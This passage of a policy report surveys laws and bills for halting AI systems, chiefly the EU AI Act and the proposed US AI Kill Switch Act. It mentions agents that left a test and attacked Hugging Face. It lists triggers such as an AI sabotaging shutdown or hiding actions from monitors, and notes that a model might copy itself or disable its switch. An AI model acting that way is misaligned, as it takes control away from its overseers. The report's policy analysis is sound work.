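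A narrower kind of coordination covers released models. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would get a low score for added ability if other models could do the same. More importantly, an equally serious finding about a competitor's model would call for a comparable response, so customers would have less reason to move from a halted model to one with the same weakness.

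Governments can also coordinate developers if they treat them alike. In June, the US government did so only in part. It ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model that people were already using. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which was not yet public, to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model more widely in July.

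Coordination can't remove the pressure completely, because a developer outside the agreement can carry on. How much that matters depends on how far behind the outsider is. The others have plenty of time for a month of tests if it would need a year to catch up, but if it is only a week behind, they will be tempted to skip the tests and may exaggerate its progress to justify doing so. A company that restarts early for this reason should therefore have to show its evidence about the competitor as well as about the repair.

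## What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of their 2026 pauses themselves, and they also chose when to resume. Legislators can take some of that choice away in three ways:

1. With a duty to build in a stop, the vendor of the invoice agent would have to supply it with a working way to halt it.
2. With a duty to use the stop, the company would have to halt the agent in stated circumstances, such as a double payment.
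3. With a public power to order a stop, an official could make the company halt the agent against its will.

If the law only requires an AI system to have a stop mechanism, the owner can choose not to use it. Where authorities can order a stop, the order may do too little or too much if the company lacks the right controls. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone.

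### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and voluntary commitments on AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement of at least one of the three kinds. Of these, only the first three in the table apply to a system in operation.

| Instrument | Who must or may act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendors, users and authorities | The running system, or its sale |
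| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central government agencies | The running system |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | The running system, or its sale |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A service that breaks safety rules |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal output, or the service |
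| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, within 96 hours | Use by a licensee who has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Perez counts a provision if it allows someone to order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it might mean withdrawing the service. Suspending a single user doesn't count, because the system keeps running for everyone else. He includes enacted laws not yet in force, and leaves out rules, such as vehicle codes, for older activities that now involve AI.

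The figure "seven of forty" makes binding stops look rarer than they are. The forty include thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately, and fourteen other texts that are mostly voluntary, such as technical standards and developers' own frameworks. Of the remaining thirteen statutes and regulations, seven contain a binding stop. The survey is also incomplete, as Perez expects. It omits Illinois, which, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), has a law on the largest models similar to California's SB 53. Perez's finding that only three instruments provide for stopping a running system matters more, because a regulator who can only end sales may leave existing copies running.

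### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires a stop button only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the Act doesn't require one for the invoice agent.

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to supply it in a form that the bank's staff can interrupt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring to a halt in a safe state. The vendor's instructions must also explain the oversight measures. The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

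Under Article 26(5), the bank must follow the vendor's instructions in monitoring the system. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its own use and inform the vendor and the national authority. Perez points out that the vendor writes the instructions and the bank has no independent means of finding the risks. Other banks can keep using the same system until they have their own reason to suspend it or someone withdraws it.

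If a system breaks the rules, a national authority can require the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. Recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, but no authority has the power to use the stop button described in Article 14.

The vendor's legal duties can also move to a company that doesn't control the system. If a reseller puts its own name on the loan system, the reseller becomes the legal provider. The company that built the system, and may still run it, then only has to cooperate with the reseller and give it information and reasonable technical access.

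Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The order has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The two stop duties start later because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In December 2026, the Act does not yet require the bank's vendor to provide a stop button or the bank to use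 one.

### Korea and Vietnam

Under Korea's older law, the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official could order a company to use a function that it was never required to build. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because no single agency is in charge of it.

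The newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall. Perez calls this the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national law he surveyed.

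Korean officials can act earlier than Vietnamese ones because they need only imminent harm, not an incident. But the harm must be to someone's life or body, so their power doesn't cover a system that is about to empty thousands of bank accounts. Vietnam makes an exception for systems that were already running when its law took effect. During a transition of 12 to 18 months, the authorities may request suspension of such a system before any incident if they determine that it risks serious harm.

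### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would enact a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

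In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the developer to tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Perez, neither law sets out what the authority should do next or gives it power to interrupt the model.

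Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems either. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI sets up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models, but does not authorise mandatory approval. On 29 September, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no provision on halting a system.

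Several proposals would go further:

| Proposal | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies: their most expensive systems | The homeland security secretary, after a "covered incident" | Not law; in a House subcommittee |
| Frontier Act | Mainly requires audits and assessments | The commerce secretary, on an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Not law; introduced in July 2026 |
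| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models in the US: those models | The company decides | Not law; blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations: agents on their networks, under national standards | No ordering power reported | Not law; introduced in September |
| California expert panel | Developers of large systems: their models | State officials, in an emergency | Recommendations only |

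The accounts of the Frontier Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act come from news reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for ways to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These methods would help a company find an agent that nobody had listed, which has to happen before anyone can stop it. WLRN described the bill in mid-September as announced but not yet introduced, and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported its introduction on 21 September.

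Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

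The company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as throttling the system or moving its work to a backup. The secretary can order action after determining that a covered incident has occurred. That means one of the following:

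- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Some of these triggers have a much lower threshold than the death toll. An agent that hid one failed step from its monitor would meet the third trigger, even if it caused no harm. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

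The bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) "or other structured testing". The Next Web notes this exemption and that the OpenAI incident arose in an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But it puts no such condition on "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the incident that prompted the bill is exempt. Congress could fix this by exempting only what happens inside the test environment.

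Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the government would have no access to developers' servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself. It would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check by audit or inspection. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary did so. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

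Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That would deter a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which earns about $1.4 million a day. But the maximum daily penalty is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from the system. The attorney general can also sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

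### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies and outside experts to study several ideas, including the kind of shutdown duty he had vetoed two years earlier. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that they were to assess whether it would be feasible to require a shutdown mechanism, with independent checks that it kept working, and that the order didn't itself require companies to install anything.

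The order also speeds up the implementation of two audit laws that Newsom signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that assessment organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register. These laws should improve the evidence for deciding whether to stop an AI system, but they don't appear to give anyone the power to order a stop.

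The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include independent testing during training, development and deployment; verified plans for shutting models down; and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

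Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, whereas the federal bill provides for checks only after someone has ordered a shutdown. The panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also suggests that state officials, rather than the companies, might choose each company's auditor. A METR employee had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

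From 7 December, legislators can propose bills based on these ideas. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto any that pass.

### Whether to require a stop

Supporters want companies to build stop mechanisms before an emergency occurs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* calls the duty a "commonsense safeguard". Perez's incident study gives some support, since technical capacity was missing in most of its agent cases, though few of those cases involved software agents. If all companies had the same duty, those that pay for a good stop mechanism would also no longer be at a competitive disadvantage, at least among the companies the duty covers.

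A minimum legal duty to build a shutdown mechanism need not specify when to use it. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a delay.

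Paul's objection has little force against the AI Kill Switch Act as written, because no doctor's practice earns $500 million from an AI system that it offers to others. But the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the thresholds could fall without another vote in Congress. Legislators who share his concern could write fixed thresholds into the statute.

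Others doubt that a kill switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. DW, the German broadcaster, says the US bill would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. These concerns don't justify letting a company go without a switch, since many systems that need stopping will not resist.

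Openly published models are harder to regulate, because a duty to stop every copy would in effect ban publication. SB 1047 avoided this by covering only versions under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, but doesn't make clear what they must do about copies that others have downloaded. Both approaches leave a gap in the coverage of downloaded copies, but requiring developers to stop every copy would end the benefits of publication even for models that pose little danger.

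TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that the government might halt a model businesses depend on. The federal bill only partly addresses this. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders. Someone ordering a shutdown could therefore judge how serious the incident was without considering which hospitals use the model. Congress could add a duty to weigh both the seriousness of the incident and the disruption from a shutdown, with an exception for emergencies that leave no time.

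The objection about government power is serious, because the secretary would make the finding, issue the order and rule on the company's first appeal. But the government used export controls to bring about the June 2026 withdrawal, without any such statute. Under the bill, it would have to find that a defined incident had occurred and explain its decision to Congress. That would restrain officials more than the June procedure did, provided Congress also stopped them from using the older powers to avoid the new limits.

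### What the texts leave out

An agent's model, harness and tools often run on different companies' computers, and Perez finds no law that provides for halting several of them at once. The laws in force don't cover the servers, the chips or the power supply. The EU Act specifies whom each company must notify, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

The order of the steps also matters, because cutting the power first may corrupt the logs that investigators need. China's 2026 measures require a provider that halts a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act would protect weights and operating records only after the secretary issues an order. A company that halted the system itself might have deleted them by then. A better rule would require the company to preserve them as soon as it learns of the incident.

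No law in the survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no standard of evidence for lifting it. If a company repaired the fault three weeks after the order, the 48-hour period for reconsideration would be over. The company could still ask a court to review the original order, but the bill provides no procedure for showing that the repair works.

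The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill on companion chatbots, dealt more clearly with restarting. If a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The thirteen existing state laws on companion chatbots do not require a chatbot to end a conversation, even when a user is in danger.
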